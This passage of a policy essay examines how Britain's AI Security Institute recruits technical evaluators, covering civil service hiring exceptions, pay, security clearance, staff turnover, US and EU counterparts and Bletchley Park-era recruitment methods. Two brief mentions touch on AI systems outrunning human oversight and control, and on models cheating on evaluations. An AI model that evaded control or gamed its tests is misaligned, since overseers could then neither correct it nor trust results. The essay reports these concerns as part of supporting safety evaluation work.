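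The taskforce got several of its first experts without asking them to give up their jobs. Yarin Gal became research director while remaining an associate professor at Oxford. David Krueger, a Cambridge academic, helped plan the research before the government's AI summit at Bletchley Park that November. The two founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, came on secondment. The taskforce also arranged for outside organisations to help build its tests. These included ARC Evals, which had already tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic, and the security firm Trail of Bits.

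Borrowing people was quick, but some soon left. Krueger returned to academia after about six months. The taskforce announced Rumman Chowdhury as a research director in October 2023, but by February she had agreed to collaborate in some other way, partly to continue her own projects.

Hogarth measured progress by adding up his researchers' years of experience with frontier AI. The total rose from three in June 2023 to more than 50 in September, 150 in October (Hogarth, 2023) and 168 by January 2024. The measure sensibly rewarded hiring experienced people, but it also rises when nobody joins, because twenty researchers who stay in their jobs add five years every three months.

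Pay was an obvious obstacle to recruitment. Hogarth's second report, quoted in Computer Weekly, said the hardest part of building the taskforce was persuading leading researchers to join the government. "We can't compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission," it said. Leading developers had also agreed to let the government test their models before release, so an evaluator at AISI could study unreleased systems from several rivals, which no single company could easily offer.

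Hogarth also needed people who understood Whitehall. Ollie Ilott, who had run the Prime Minister's domestic private office, became the taskforce's director. The taskforce followed DSIT's usual rules on conflicts of interest and on the jobs people could take after leaving. These rules matter a great deal when many recruits come from the companies whose models they will test.

### Permission to skip the competition

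British law normally requires the civil service to fill its jobs by fair and open competition, which means advertising them and choosing on merit. The Civil Service Commission, an independent regulator, enforces the rule. Section 12 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act lets the Commission make an exception if the needs of the civil service justify one or if the appointment is part of a government employment scheme.

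AISI relied on the first ground. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes the business case that DSIT made in 2024. DSIT argued that AISI had to build its team quickly to meet an urgent goal and needed technical skills that it couldn't find elsewhere in government. The candidates were also used to starting a job within about a week of applying, so a department that leaves an advert open for three weeks is too slow for them.

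The Commission and AISI then tried out what they called class approvals. With an ordinary exception, the question is whether a particular person may have a particular job. With a class approval, the Commission agrees in advance to a type of job and a method of hiring, and AISI can then appoint a small number of people who fit. The conditions were fairly strict:

- The job had to be of an approved type.
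- Candidates had to pass technical and behavioural interviews.
- AISI had to report regularly on how it used the approvals, and the Commission monitored it.
- The Commission published every exception it approved at Pay Band 2 and above.

After AISI improved its processes and reporting, the Commission let DSIT use more exceptions. It has since extended the approach to other organisations.

Class approvals therefore removed the open advert and the wait for a separate decision on each person, but candidates still had to be assessed. The approvals probably sped up hiring, as Wallich and the Commission both say, though the Commission was describing its own scheme and neither gives hiring times from before and after the approvals. The exceptions are meant to bring in specialists for a fixed period, so they are better suited to starting a team than to keeping one.

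The public can check only part of this. Pay Band 2 is the director level of the senior civil service, and most evaluators are on much lower grades, so the public has to trust the Commission's monitoring of their appointments.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) still uses open competition for some jobs, including its most senior one. In June 2026, its *Director AISI* advert invited applications under the normal rules. Shortlisted candidates had a fireside chat, a take-home task and an exercise with staff before the final panel interview. Henry de Zoete was in the post by 7 September, the date of a letter to him from Byrne (2026), *Business and Trade Committee meeting*. If de Zoete came through that competition, it took about three months at most. That is fast for such a senior job, but it would be too slow for a researcher who expects an answer in a week.

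### How AISI chooses people

The careers page of the AI Security Institute (AISI), *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, describes the usual hiring process for technical staff. Applicants send a CV and a short statement. They then take one or two skills tests, such as a technical interview or a coding exercise at home, and have two to four interviews, including one with AISI's leaders. AISI does not require candidates for its other jobs to answer interview questions in the rigid format that civil service interviewers often expect.

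Wallich thinks two well-meant civil service practices, hiding candidates' names and putting everyone before a standard panel, make unusual technical talent harder to spot. Hiding names is meant to prevent favouritism and prejudice, but in a small research field a candidate's published work may be the best evidence of ability, and a recruiter cannot read it without learning who wrote it. A practical test avoids some of this conflict because the marker needs to see only the answers.

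AISI has also begun to use AI in its hiring. By November 2026 its adverts said that AI tools might summarise applications and help staff decide which to read first, though people would make every decision.

### What the jobs pay

Most of AISI's technical offers fall between £65,000 and £145,000. The table shows the rates in the cyber team's advert in November 2026.

| Level | Total pay | Base salary | Technical allowance |
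| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | £65,000–£75,000 | £40,850 | £24,150–£34,150 |
| 4 | £85,000–£95,000 | £48,540 | £36,460–£46,460 |
| 5 | £105,000–£115,000 | £63,165 | £41,835–£51,835 |
| 6 | £125,000–£135,000 | £76,475 | £48,525–£58,525 |
| 7 | £145,000 | £76,475 | £68,525 |

The allowance lets AISI pay specialists more without moving them to a higher civil service grade. Levels 6 and 7 have the same base salary and differ in pay only because of the allowance. Staff can spend the allowance as they like, but it does not count towards their pension. AISI contributes 28.97% of base salary, or about £22,000 a year at Level 7. If the same rate applied to total pay, the contribution would be about £42,000.

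Between August and November 2026, the base salaries in AISI's adverts rose by 2.5%, and the allowances fell by the same amount in pounds. Total pay therefore stayed the same, but a new recruit at Level 7 gained about £540 a year in pension contributions.

These are good salaries for the British public sector. The Director's job started at £100,000, less than a Level 5 researcher earns. In October 2026, the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, advertised a senior scientist's job, *Distinguished Scientist, Sovereign Language Modelling*, at £96,000 to £115,000.

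AI companies pay much more. America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* puts the top of the US federal pay scales at around $250,000 and calls this a fraction of what industry offers even a median AI specialist. The think tank, founded by former Trump administration officials, was arguing for changes to government hiring, so it had a reason to stress the gap. But Hogarth had conceded in 2023 that the UK government could not match companies on pay, and AISI's top technical rate has been worth less than $250,000 at every exchange rate of the past ten years.

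### Nationality and clearance

AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and will sponsor their visas. Its other staff have to meet the ordinary civil service rules, for example by holding Commonwealth citizenship or the right to live in Britain indefinitely. The Director had to meet them too. The looser rule for technical jobs helps AISI a good deal, since the people it most wants work at a few companies and universities, many of them in America. AISI's *Our fourth progress report* (2024) announced plans for an office in San Francisco, so that people could work for the British government without moving to London.

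Security clearance is a harder problem because the higher levels usually require years of residence in Britain. Everyone needs a criminal record check and a basic check of identity and background. Not every job needs more, but AISI strongly prefers members of its cyber team to be eligible for a Counter Terrorist Check. According to the careers page, that check and the next level, Security Check, usually require at least two years of recent residence. According to its advert, the programme manager's job called for Security Check and, normally, five years of residence. Developed Vetting, the highest of these levels, usually requires at least ten years.

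A researcher from California can therefore join AISI with a visa and start testing models, but will probably have to wait years to see the most secret material. Wallich says that slow and restrictive clearance can stop experts without a long history in Britain from sharing their knowledge in classified settings. DSIT argued for having government evaluators partly on the grounds that only governments could run tests that depended on very sensitive knowledge, and newcomers from abroad are least able to join those tests.

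### How fast AISI grew, and who left

The figures for technical staff come from AISI's progress reports and its 2026 adverts. The last column gives the average monthly gain since the row above.

| Date | Technical staff | All staff | Gain in technical staff per month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 2023 | 1 | | |
| February 2024 | 23 | | About 3 |
| May 2024 | Over 30 | | About 2 |
| June 2026 | Over 100 | About 200 | About 3 |

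AISI has therefore added an average of two or three technical people a month since it began. In February 2024 it aimed to have 50 to 60 by the end of the year, but at this pace it would have had 44 to 51.

Class approvals did not visibly speed up AISI's growth, which is a little surprising. The comparison is rough, because AISI may have counted "technical researchers" in 2024 more narrowly than "technical staff" in 2026. The figures also show only the net gain, and a larger organisation loses more people each month, so AISI would have had to hire faster just to keep growing at the same rate. Hogarth's two reports in 2024 gave the number of researchers but not of applicants, so they do not show whether AISI was short of good candidates or slow to appoint them.

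Departures among the leaders are easier to trace. In February 2024 Hogarth tried to attract applicants with the chance to work with Irving, Gal, Chris Summerfield and Jade Leung, formerly of OpenAI. In mid-2026 the AI Security Institute still listed Irving as chief scientist, Summerfield as research director and Leung as chief technology officer. By November its careers page described Irving and Gal as former staff. Leung gave up her full-time role at the end of September for personal reasons, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She became the institute's vice-chair and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University.

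So three of the four had left the jobs that Hogarth had used to attract others. All of them had stayed at least a couple of years, which is respectable in such a competitive field, but AISI had to replace much of its scientific leadership at once. It advertised for a chief research officer in June, and in October it was also inviting expressions of interest in a research director's job. Four of the eight listings on its job board that month were open invitations like this, which let it collect names before it had a vacancy.

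### The United States and the European Union

AISI's American counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It is part of NIST, in the Commerce Department. In December 2025, NIST (2025) advertised for evaluators in Washington or San Francisco at $120,579 to $195,200 a year. The advert stayed open for 25 days, and candidates had to apply through the government's general jobs website.

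Ordinary federal hiring is slow. The America First Policy Institute blames rules that make agencies rank candidates by score and interview a set number of them. Congress and past administrations adopted these rules to prevent favouritism. Strong protection against dismissal also makes managers wary of hiring anyone they are unsure about. Direct-hire authority lets agencies avoid some of these obstacles by appointing people without the usual ranking. congress.wiki's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) summarises a bill that would extend until 2035 NIST's power to hire critical technical experts. CAISI has also looked for people outside the federal payroll. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* mentions guest researchers and arrangements with non-profits as well as federal jobs.

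Money limits the centre more than hiring law does. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to an Associated Press report in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). That would pay for 51 to 83 evaluators at the advertised salaries, with nothing left for computers, pensions or managers. Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief science adviser, agreed in January 2026 that the centre could use more resources, FedScoop (2026) reported.

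CAISI's leadership has also been unstable. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. Chris Fall replaced him but resigned in July after three months, and NIST's head, Arvind Raman, became acting director (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters (2026, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*), which cited the news website The Information.

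By November the centre had stopped publishing its research and still had no permanent head. Its officials were reporting informally to the White House. Critics told the Associated Press that politicians might soften or suppress its findings, while others thought that being closer to the President could bring it more money and influence. Recruiting must be hard in the meantime. A government that pays less than industry has to attract researchers with important work, and evaluators who cannot publish their results, or don't know who their next boss will be, have less reason to accept the lower pay.

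The European Union gave its AI Office more legal power than either of the others. The European Commission set up the office in 2024 and said in May of that year that it would employ more than 140 people, including lawyers, economists and administrators. That total is therefore not comparable with AISI's 100 technical staff. Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, the office can evaluate general-purpose models itself, or the Commission can appoint independent experts to do it. This gives the office access to some rare skills without having to hire the people who have them. It advertised its first technical jobs as contract posts on the EU's standard pay grades, which leave little room to outbid a company for a particular person.

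### More work for the same people

In late November 2026, AISI's two directors warned in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) that AI might advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, though they stressed how uncertain this was. AISI also saw "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that these methods would work on more powerful systems, according to *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026).

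Burnham read parts of the letter to a parliamentary committee on 30 November. According to the transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), he called for independent experts to check whether developers were managing the risks properly, perhaps from inside the companies' own laboratories. Placing five evaluators at each of four companies would take 20 people, or up to a fifth of AISI's technical staff, and AISI would need seven to ten months to replace them at its usual pace.

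## Which of Bletchley Park's methods would work for recruiting AI evaluators?

If AISI had to find 20 more evaluators at short notice, it would do best to copy what Denniston did before the war, when he met likely recruits early, gave them a taste of the work and kept a list. Asking trusted people for names would also work, under tighter rules than he had. Puzzle contests would probably bring in one or two people. Training able outsiders could bring in more, but only if AISI had enough senior staff to supervise them. No democratic government is likely to repeat Bletchley's later expansion, which depended on sending thousands of people to jobs they had not chosen.

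### What has changed since 1939

Denniston had few rivals for the people he wanted, since King's could not even promise Turing a permanent job. Today AI companies compete even for beginners. Anthropic advertised four-month research fellowships for 2026, open to promising people "regardless of previous experience". It offered £2,310 a week in Britain, plus about $15,000 a month for computing. Over a full year, that stipend would come to about £120,000, more than AISI pays a Level 5 researcher. If a government waits to recruit people until they are well known, it will often have to compete with a company that already knows them.

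The war also made people willing to work at Bletchley Park, and later the state could compel them to. An AI researcher can turn down a government job, or take it and resign a year later.

Secrecy was Denniston's best justification for recruiting privately. The AI Security Institute can describe most of its work in public and offers recruits the chance to publish their research, so it needs another reason to skip open competition. Hiring only by word of mouth may also put women or ethnic minorities at a disadvantage, which the institute would have to justify under the Equality Act 2010.

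Conflicts of interest are also a bigger problem than they were at Bletchley. Adcock had nothing to gain or lose from what his recruits found in German messages. Today, many of the people best able to judge a candidate work for the companies whose models the candidate would test. Many of the best candidates have also worked at those companies and may own shares in them. Shareholdings are at least easier to uncover than Cairncross's spying for the Soviet Union was, because an employer can ask about them. It can then keep the owner away from tests of that company's models.

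### A list made before the crisis

Denniston's emergency list worked because the people on it had agreed to come and his staff had already met many of them. The declaration of war then released them from their ordinary jobs. An AI emergency might not have a clear starting date, and a researcher at an AI company could be busiest the week the government called.

The rest of the method is easy to reproduce. If AISI invited 60 academics and non-profit researchers to spend two paid weeks a year on a real evaluation, they would contribute 120 weeks of work, about as much as two or three full-time evaluators do in a year. The guests would keep up with current tools, and AISI's staff would see who was good. Denniston's courses served both purposes, though he ran them for only a year or two and the methods he taught were changing more slowly than evaluation tools are now.

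A list would be especially useful for security clearance, because AISI could start the checks years before it needed anyone and find out early who was not eligible. AISI already collects names through open invitations to express interest, but the people who send in CVs have not promised to come, and AISI has not seen them work.

Employers in the field want something similar. MATS, a research fellowship in AI safety, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leaders and funders in late 2025. Some wanted four-week work trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many people as a longer fellowship does but would produce less research.

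### Trusted spotters

Adcock was useful as a spotter because he had done codebreaking himself and could watch students for years. Fellowship mentors are in a similar position today. According to the MATS interviews, employers learned more from having worked with a candidate, or from a trusted colleague who had, than from credentials, interviews or even publications. Ordinary academic references were of little use to them because "every professor says their students are brilliant".

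It is less clear that this trust is justified. MATS (2026) analysed its own selection and found that a reference from an AI safety organisation was the type most strongly linked to being chosen. Such references were only modestly linked to mentors' later ratings of fellows, and other facts in the application accounted for most of that link. Mentors ranked 4.4% of applicants with a referee from an unrelated industry as people they might take, compared with 9.2% of other applicants, according to MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?*. Those applicants may have been weaker, but a mentor also can't easily interpret praise from a stranger in another field.

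Even experts change their minds about people. Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, cites a senior researcher who looked back at ratings of 60 junior researchers' promise. The average rating had changed by only 0.05 points out of ten, but individual changes had a standard deviation of 1.37 points. The two who turned out best were initially rated "somewhat above average" and "below average". Recruiters should therefore prefer spotters who have supervised a candidate to those who have only met them.

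Spotters can also overlook qualified people they know. Beaman, Keleher and Magruder's *Do Job Networks Disadvantage Women?* found that men in a hiring drive for a firm in Malawi referred few women, although they could name qualified women when asked for them. Denniston asked for "men of the professor type" and got nearly all men. At almost no cost, a modern recruiter could ask every spotter to recommend women as well, and seek recommendations from people outside the usual universities and companies.

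The conflict of interest is harder to remove. The head of a company's safety team has an incentive to keep the best people and recommend the others. A recommendation could also put a friend in charge of testing the company's next model. AISI would be safer if it relied mostly on academics and fellowship mentors who do not work for the companies, and gave no spotter a say in the final hiring decision.

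### Recruits who recruit

Welchman's chain worked because he knew what Hut 6 needed, had taught many of his recruits and would suffer if they were no good. An experiment in Kolkata shows why these conditions matter. Beaman and Magruder (2012), in *Who Gets the Job Referral?*, recruited 561 men by knocking on doors and paid them 135 rupees, more than a typical day's income there, to complete a survey and logic puzzles, such as filling a four-by-four grid with coloured squares without repeating a colour in any row or column.

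The researchers then offered to pay each man to bring back a male friend or relative who would be good at the puzzles. Some would get a fixed fee, and others would get a bonus that depended on the friend's score. Before the friends started, the researchers told the men who had been promised a bonus that they would get all of it whatever the score. This removed any reason to help the friend during the test, so the experiment measured only whom the men had chosen.

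About 72% of the men came back with somebody. Under a fixed fee, a man's own score barely predicted the score of the person he brought. Under the larger bonus, a man who had scored one standard deviation higher brought someone who scored about 0.4 standard deviations higher. Good performers evidently knew who was able, but picked those people only when they had something to gain. Weak performers could not tell, however much the researchers offered. The larger bonus also made men about eight percentage points more likely to bring a colleague and seven points less likely to bring a relative.

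Two hours of puzzles are very different from a research career, and the men had no continuing relationship with the employer. Still, the result suggests that AISI should ask its best evaluators, rather than everyone, to recommend candidates. It may not need to pay them a bonus, because an evaluator in a small team who recommends a weak friend has to work with that friend.

Large referral bonuses can even do harm. Friebel, Heinz and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned referral schemes to a grocery chain's shops and found that bigger bonuses brought in more but weaker candidates. The schemes still cut staff turnover by 15%. Referred staff stayed longer, but most of the reduction came from other staff staying longer, apparently because they liked having a say in hiring.

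*The Value of Hiring through Employee Referrals* (Burks, Cowgill and colleagues, 2015) covers nine large firms in call centres, trucking and technology. Referred workers were no more productive than others on most measures, but they were much less likely to quit, and in the technology firms they produced more patents. AISI has to replace several scientific leaders, so lower turnover may be the best argument for referrals there. The study gives little reason to think that a referred candidate will be a better evaluator than another candidate who passes the same test.

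### How well do tests work?

Psychologists measure how well a selection method works by the correlation between people's scores and their later performance. A correlation of 0 means the scores don't help predict performance, and 1 means they predict it perfectly. An employer can observe performance only among the people it hired, whose scores tend to be bunched together, and this makes the method look weaker than it is. Researchers therefore adjust the correlation upwards to estimate how well the method would work among all applicants.

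*Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) showed that the usual adjustment for bunched scores had often been much too large. The adjustment came from studies that tested applicants before hiring them. But about 80% of studies tested existing employees, who had almost never been hired on the basis of that test, so their scores were not very bunched. Some other psychologists think the new figures are too low, especially for tests of general mental ability.

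The table gives the old and new estimates from *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). The last column converts the new estimate into the chance that the higher scorer of two random applicants will be the better worker, where 50% is no better than a coin toss. The conversion assumes that scores and performance both follow a bell curve.

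| Method | Estimate in 1998 | Estimate in 2022 | Higher scorer is the better worker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 64% |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 63% |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 61% |
| General mental ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 60% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | 56% |
| Years of job experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | 52% |

In a structured interview, every candidate answers the same planned questions, and the interviewers score the answers the same way. A chat over sherry is a very unstructured interview. Years of experience, which Hogarth added up to measure the taskforce's progress, rank last. That may be a little unfair to Hogarth, since the estimate covers all sorts of jobs and experience of frontier AI was very rare in 2023.

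Even structured interviews vary a great deal in how well they predict performance. Sackett and colleagues estimate that in about one setting in ten, the correlation would be below 0.18, which is worse than the average unstructured interview. Combining methods helps. The correlation averaged 0.47 across every combination of up to five common methods. AISI's usual mixture of skills tests and several interviews therefore makes sense, provided the interviewers plan their questions.

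The most relevant evidence on AI researchers comes from a coding test for applicants to the MATS fellowship. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* covers three rounds of the fellowship. In a random pair of one successful and one unsuccessful applicant, the successful one had the higher coding score 70% to 78% of the time. Among those admitted, however, scores had almost no correlation with mentors' later ratings (−0.11, −0.18 and 0.02, in groups of 57 to 71 fellows).

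MATS's figures don't quite justify its conclusion that it should drop the coding test or rely on it less. Mentors rated only people accepted partly for their coding scores, so a useful test could look useless, as chess skill might have among the codebreakers. MATS has better grounds for saying that selection is uncertain, because everything it knew from the applications explained between 8% and 34% of the differences in mentors' ratings, depending on the round.

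### A network or an open pool?

These tests matter more to an employer that recruits strangers. Suppose 10,000 people apply for evaluators' jobs and 100 of them are suitable. A test that passes 80% of the suitable people and 5% of the rest would pass 80 suitable people and 495 unsuitable ones. If the staff instead named 200 people they know, of whom 40 were suitable, the same test would pass 32 suitable people and eight unsuitable ones.

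This is a very good test. Suppose one applicant in 100 is suitable. A method with a correlation of about 0.4, roughly that of a structured interview, would pass only about 60% of the suitable applicants if it passed 20% of the unsuitable ones. The table shows both cases.

| | Open pool | Network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People tested | 10,000 | 200 |
| Suitable people | 100 | 40 |
| Good test: people who pass | 575, of whom 80 are suitable (14%) | 40, of whom 32 are suitable (80%) |
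| Ordinary test: people who pass | 2,040, of whom 60 are suitable (3%) | 56, of whom 24 are suitable (43%) |

The network is much quicker to screen, and a mediocre test works far better on it, because the staff have already done much of the selection. This is probably why GC&CS managed without any real test. But the network contains only 40 of the 100 suitable people, so recruiting only through it misses the other 60, however good they are.

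The right choice depends on how many people the employer needs. A unit that wants 20 evaluators could fill every post from the network in either case. A unit that wants 50 could not, even with the good test. It could start with the network and then test the other 9,800 people, of whom 535 would pass and 48 of those would be suitable. Somebody would have to interview all 535, so a second good test would be a better investment than more interviewers.

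Real open pools are just as hard to screen. *New talent is coming to AI safety*, which draws on 25 interviews with job-seekers and organisations, describes one employer that had received 670 applications for a single post. Reading them at five minutes each would take 56 hours. At 30 seconds each, a pace one interviewee described, it would take less than six, but nobody can judge unfamiliar experience that quickly. Some CVs matched the advert so closely that recruiters didn't believe them, and on a call the applicants could not discuss the experience they had listed. The same employers left posts unfilled for months.

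MATS had about 2,200 applicants for its summer 2026 round and used an AI model to help narrow them to about 600. AI has made an open pool easier to screen, but it has also made the applications less informative. A larger pool also doesn't automatically produce better recruits. In MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)*, mentors' average ratings stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of ten over four rounds, though mentors may have been rating fellows relative to one another.

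### Puzzle contests

The Telegraph contest was useful because recruiters followed it up with interviews, and because no other employer was writing to the entrants. Today any company can read a published list of winners and make the first offer.

GCHQ still sets public puzzles, and says they attract the kind of problem-solvers it wants. According to Spyscape, the man who looks after them, known only as Colin, recalled that the winner of one very hard newspaper puzzle later joined the agency and now helps to set them. One recruit in several years is a welcome extra from a Christmas puzzle, but too few to staff a department.

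A contest to find weaknesses in an AI model would be more useful to AISI than a crossword, because it resembles the job. It could also reach people whom no spotter knows. But a contestant working at home may let an AI system do most of it. When MATS offered applicants a test of their research judgment, it needed a special grade, "Cheated", for people who had misused AI tools (MATS, *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*).

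Banning AI altogether would be a mistake, since evaluators use it every day. AISI could let contestants use any tools they like, then invite the best to explain their results in person and change the experiment on the spot. Contestants who didn't understand their own experiment would struggle to do either.

### Training and fellowships

Tuck could train classicists quickly because he knew exactly what they would have to read. An evaluator's job is less predictable, since each new model may behave in ways that existing tests miss. A short course can teach someone to build and run a standard test, but it probably can't teach them to notice when the test measures the wrong thing.

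The nearest modern equivalent is ARENA, a five-week course in London that teaches programming and research methods for AI safety. In summer 2026 it had 571 applicants, and 26 people finished. Those 26 included specialists in epidemiology, neuroscience and particle physics. The course spent one week on evaluations, and participants' average rating of their own skill in evaluations rose from 3.7 to 7.3 out of ten over the whole course. They estimated that learning all the material alone would have taken nearly ten weeks.

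Nobody tested whether the participants were that much better. The job results are also weaker than they look, because the six participants who had full-time jobs in AI safety or alignment waiting for them had all received their offers before the course began. Two others were in hiring processes that the course had led to. The agency found out within weeks whether Tuck's students could translate a message, rather than asking them to rate themselves.

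Some trainees do reach AISI. Joseph Bloom, who heads its work on model transparency, is a former MATS fellow, according to MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*. ARENA and LASR Labs, another London research programme, both list AISI among their alumni's employers. LASR Labs says that 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security, but neither programme says how many went to AISI.

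Thomas-Walters checked 17 such programmes and found that none had published a comparison with similar people who had not taken part. A programme that picks the most determined applicants will have impressive alumni even if it teaches them nothing. Thomas-Walters suggests looking up what happened to applicants who were narrowly rejected, since they were probably about as able as those narrowly accepted. Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that its main aim is to get strong people into the field sooner, and that those people may well have entered it anyway.

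This matters a lot to donors but less to a government recruiter. AISI needs to know only whether a fellow is good, not whether the fellowship made them good, and a mentor who has watched the fellow for three months can help it judge. When MATS asked its alumni how the programme had helped them, 32 mentioned greater skill, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Being known to the right people seems to be a large part of what they gained.

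There are plenty of beginners. Weronika Żurek, cited by Thomas-Walters, estimates that between 2,000 and 2,500 people will finish AI safety research programmes in 2026, and 20 new evaluators would be about 1% of them. But there are too few senior people to supervise beginners. According to the MATS interviews, this is why employers wait for recruits who already need little help, even when they have the money to hire more people. If a senior evaluator can supervise four trainees, AISI would need five senior evaluators for 20 trainees, and would lose part of those evaluators' own work for months.

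Tiltman chose classicists partly because nobody else was hiring them. AISI could likewise look for experimental scientists, security testers and accident investigators who have not yet thought of working on AI. It might have less competition for them at first, but a company could hire them away as soon as AISI had trained them. A contract that asked trainees to stay for two years would help, though evaluators who stayed only because of it might not be worth keeping.

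### Will AI tools do the work of the Wrens?

GC&CS could hire thousands of support staff because it had divided much of the work into tasks that a careful newcomer could learn in a few weeks, and the state could supply the newcomers. Both conditions have largely disappeared. AI systems can already write test code and read through long records, so a government is unlikely to need large numbers of people for this work.

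Automating tests won't necessarily reduce the number of evaluators needed. The bombes saved more labour on each key than people could have done by hand, yet the staff still grew about as fast as the number of runs. The same could happen in testing. Suppose a team runs 100 tests a month, and each takes eight hours to build and run and two hours to interpret, for a total of 1,000 hours. If AI tools cut the building and running to one hour, the same tests take 300 hours. But there are more models to test, and each may need many attempts. If the team now runs 400 tests, it needs 1,200 hours, including 800 to interpret the results, compared with 200 before.

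In this example the total rises by a fifth, but the need for expert judgment quadruples. New machines at Bletchley mainly created jobs for operators and clerks, whereas AI tools would mostly create work for people who can tell whether a model has cheated or whether a surprising result is a mistake in the test. The team could use another AI system to interpret the results, but somebody would have to check that system too, especially if it came from the company whose model is being tested.

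According to the MATS interviews, senior engineers got much more out of AI tools than junior ones, who often accepted badly designed code that somebody later had to rewrite. Employers expected to need fewer people for junior technical work within two to five years, and more people with good judgment about research. This could worsen the shortage of senior staff, because people have usually acquired that judgment through junior work.

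AISI will still need some support staff. Roughly half its people are not technical, and somebody has to arrange the computers, contracts and security checks. These staff need to be good at their jobs and willing to stay, so AISI can't recruit them the way the navy recruited Wrens.

### Closed and fast, or open and slower?

Jade Leung, then one of AISI's leaders, has argued for closed hiring as a way to compete for "highly technical, globally sought-after talent", and said AISI had worked with the regulator to devise a process that let it do so. Kate Owen, who runs the Civil Service Commission, said the Commission had helped "not by lowering standards" but by applying its principles flexibly. Peter Wallich, the former AISI adviser, also thinks that standard civil service procedures can hide unusual ability.

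The case for recruiting through personal contacts is strongest when a team is new. In early 2023, DSIT had one AI researcher and would have struggled to write a good test for strangers, let alone mark thousands of answers. A few excellent recruits found through personal contacts could then have helped to choose the rest. Slow hiring also risks losing candidates. One candidate in *New talent is coming to AI safety* went through eight stages in eight months for a job managing a small team, and a company could have hired that person in a fraction of the time.

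Sir Stafford Northcote and Sir Charles Trevelyan's 1854 report, which led to civil service examinations, made the classic case for open competition. They thought patronage filled government offices with people who could not have succeeded elsewhere, and wanted an independent board to examine all candidates. AISI's technical interviews partly meet that objection, because a friend of the staff still has to pass them. But they don't help an able stranger who never hears of the job. In Malawi, for example, qualified women missed out because men did not think of recommending them.

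Open competition also protects the evaluators' reputation. If AISI reported that a company's model was safe, and friends at AISI had recruited several of the testers from that company, the public would have some reason to doubt the result even if the tests were excellent. GC&CS never had this problem, because nobody outside knew whom it had hired, and a correct decrypt was usually easy to recognize because it was readable German.

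Closed hiring is therefore easiest to defend for a small founding team and for real emergencies. AISI, with about 100 technical staff, is no longer a small founding team. It has enough people to set and mark a serious test, and it will increasingly have already considered the people its staff know.

Open hiring need not be slow, either. Much of the delay comes from waiting until a vacancy has opened and applications have arrived before assessing anyone. AISI could let anyone take its skills test under supervision at any time of year, and keep the results for a year or two. It could then advertise a post briefly and interview the best people within days, whether they came through a fellowship, a friend or a newspaper puzzle. It could also do something neither GC&CS nor MATS did, which is to keep everyone's scores and compare them with the work of the people it hired, including a few with lower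 scores than usual.
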